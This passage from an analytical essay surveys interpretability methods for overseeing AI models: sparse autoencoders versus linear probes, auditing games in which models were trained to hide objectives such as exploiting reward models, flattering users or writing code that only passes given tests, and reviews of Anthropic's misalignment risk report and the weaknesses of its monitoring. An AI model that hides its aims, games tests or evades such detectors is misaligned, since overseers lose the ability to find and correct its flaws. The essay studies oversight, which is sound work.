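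In a later post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that they had wanted the autoencoders to outperform other methods. Several times they got a promising result, but the improvement disappeared when they looked for a stronger method to compare it with. This is a good reason to be wary of reports that features detect something well when they are compared only with guessing.

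For a harm that people can describe and illustrate, then, a linear probe is currently the better detector. It also takes little compute, and Smith and colleagues expect that developers could use such probes to monitor leading models. But the probes' success doesn't prove them reliable enough for rare dangers. Even if all 3,850 test prompts had been harmless and the probe had flagged none of them, the test could not have ruled out false-alarm rates much below one in a thousand. A probe also explains less than a feature, which comes with a label that someone can test. The probe is a direction that separates two sets of examples, and people can use it without knowing why it works. Smith and colleagues suggest that their probes may capture a mixture of many concepts.

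### Looking for what nobody has named

A probe needs examples, so it can't detect a danger that nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, think dictionaries are useful in such cases. They point out that dictionaries gave disappointing results when researchers wanted to detect, steer towards or remove a known concept, but succeeded when researchers didn't know which concept they were looking for.

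In one success, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of a large set of news headlines, picked the features that best predicted how much attention each headline received, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. More of these hypotheses passed statistical tests than those produced by other methods, and people rated them as more helpful. Another success came from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. When a model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. Experiments confirmed that the model had selected its rhyme in advance.

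Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable feature does less damage in this role. A researcher who gets a false lead will find out when she tests it, and will have lost only some time, whereas an alarm with the same flaw fails to go off when it is needed. But an overseer also needs to know how many dangers produced no lead, and testing the leads doesn't show that.

Auditing games are the most direct test of whether features help people discover a hidden danger. Researchers give a model a secret flaw, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI models, and to hide this. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the objective, which shows that hidden objectives can be discovered. But with so few teams, which differed in skill and in the kind of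 access they had, the game can't show how much any one tool contributed. Human investigators also can't play again once they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by replacing the teams with an AI agent. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them all not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

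The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another language model write many openings for texts, which the model under investigation then continued, and it required no access to the investigated model's internals. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit for any type of model. They helped most with a model that was sceptical about proposals to regulate AI. The agent discovered this scepticism in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with features about regulation and criticism of government. With several other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

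Some of the failures were the agent's. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The dictionary offered a relevant clue, features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues also used an existing dictionary and activations from 50 generic prompts, so they could easily have missed a feature that was active only in the right context.

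These results are awkward for Peng, Movva and colleagues because an auditing game is a search for something unknown, where features should have had the advantage. In their 2025 abstract, they wrote that the distinction "cleanly separates" the good results from the bad. They dropped the word "cleanly" in *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Discovering a model's concepts may be a different task from discovering what is wrong with it, since a flawed model also has millions of ordinary concepts.

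Planted flaws have a weakness as evidence, because researchers create them by briefly training a model on a narrow set of examples. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts because it was misled by the parameter names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

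They collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict the outcomes without running the model. The agent read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. In some tests it could also inspect the model's internals up to five times. A sparse autoencoder, for example, gave it the 15 most active features, with labels, at up to 32 places in the text per request. This resembles the test of understanding in which people read a model's feature labels and then try to predict how its answers will change.

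The features did not improve the agent's predictions, and neither did natural language autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about activations. The result held for two models under study, for agents from three companies, and after Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions. The tools influenced the predictions, but good hints and misleading ones cancelled out. The relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour usually both appeared in the tools' output, but a causal link between them almost never did. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow the agent to change any features, because that would have been too much like running the experiment. The result therefore counts against reading features but leaves experimenting with them untested.

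### What a risk report rests on

In practice, developers combine many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The part on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) argues for eight claims, none of which is that people have surveyed or understood what is inside the models.

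The claim most relevant to an overseer is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that nobody knows about. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of its earlier models, experiments in which it designed training processes to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of the models themselves. A reliabilist would count the first as a track record and the last as validation. Evidence from inside a model would mainly be part of the assessment. Such evidence helped Anthropic's researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, but people had already noticed that fault, and it is much harder to infer that no unnoticed fault exists.

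Three researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

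The main reason for confidence is the models' limited ability, which is not evidence that either a survey or a detector works. This reason will weaken as models improve, and Anthropic would then need to replace it altogether. If the detectors had been the main reason, better models would have required better detectors.

The review also shows that the current arrangement is far from the certification Schmidt and Blatt have in mind. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, a certifier who can't examine the system is largely judging the developer's description of it. METR expects to work on different terms in future.

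### A scan or a full account

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of more research on mechanistic interpretability. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A scan is a more modest goal than a survey, because a radiologist can find a tumour before it causes symptoms and without accounting for every cell. Smith and colleagues are far less optimistic about sparse autoencoders, but they similarly suggest that a decent approximation of what a model computes might be enough to tell whether it is only pretending to share its developers' aims, even if nobody ever finds a complete list of its true features.

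AI Frontiers published its essay the following month in reply to such hopes. It mainly argues that language models are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph. If such a short explanation were accurate, the essay argues, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. The explanation will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

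The point about length is a strong objection to explaining a whole model briefly, but a weaker one to a scan, which only has to answer one question at a time. A linear probe with a few thousand weights detected harmful intent almost perfectly in a model with nine billion weights. The point about unusual cases applies to both scans and explanations, since any detector tested on ordinary cases may fail on unusual ones.

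The essay also cites the field's record of methods that once looked promising, including maps of which parts of an image a network relied on. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in the network's layers with random numbers. The essay also describes how researchers at DeepMind took months to find the components behind one task in a 70-billion-weight model, and a slight change in the task's format made those components less useful. Its conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" goes too far, because researchers have rebuilt InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand and changed a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by swapping features. But neither result gives an overseer a usable detector, and on that point, work since May 2025 has done little to prove the essay wrong.

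The AI Frontiers essay recommends working from the top down instead, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthening or suppressing them. It suggests that Amodei's MRI comparison supports this approach, because an MRI shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. Linear probes read patterns of this kind, so their good results also favour the approach. However, researchers who look for honesty this way usually start from examples of honest and dishonest behaviour. Doctors learned to read scans by comparing them with what surgeons and pathologists later found in the same patients. So far, researchers have made such comparisons for well-hidden aims only in models where they planted the aims themselves.
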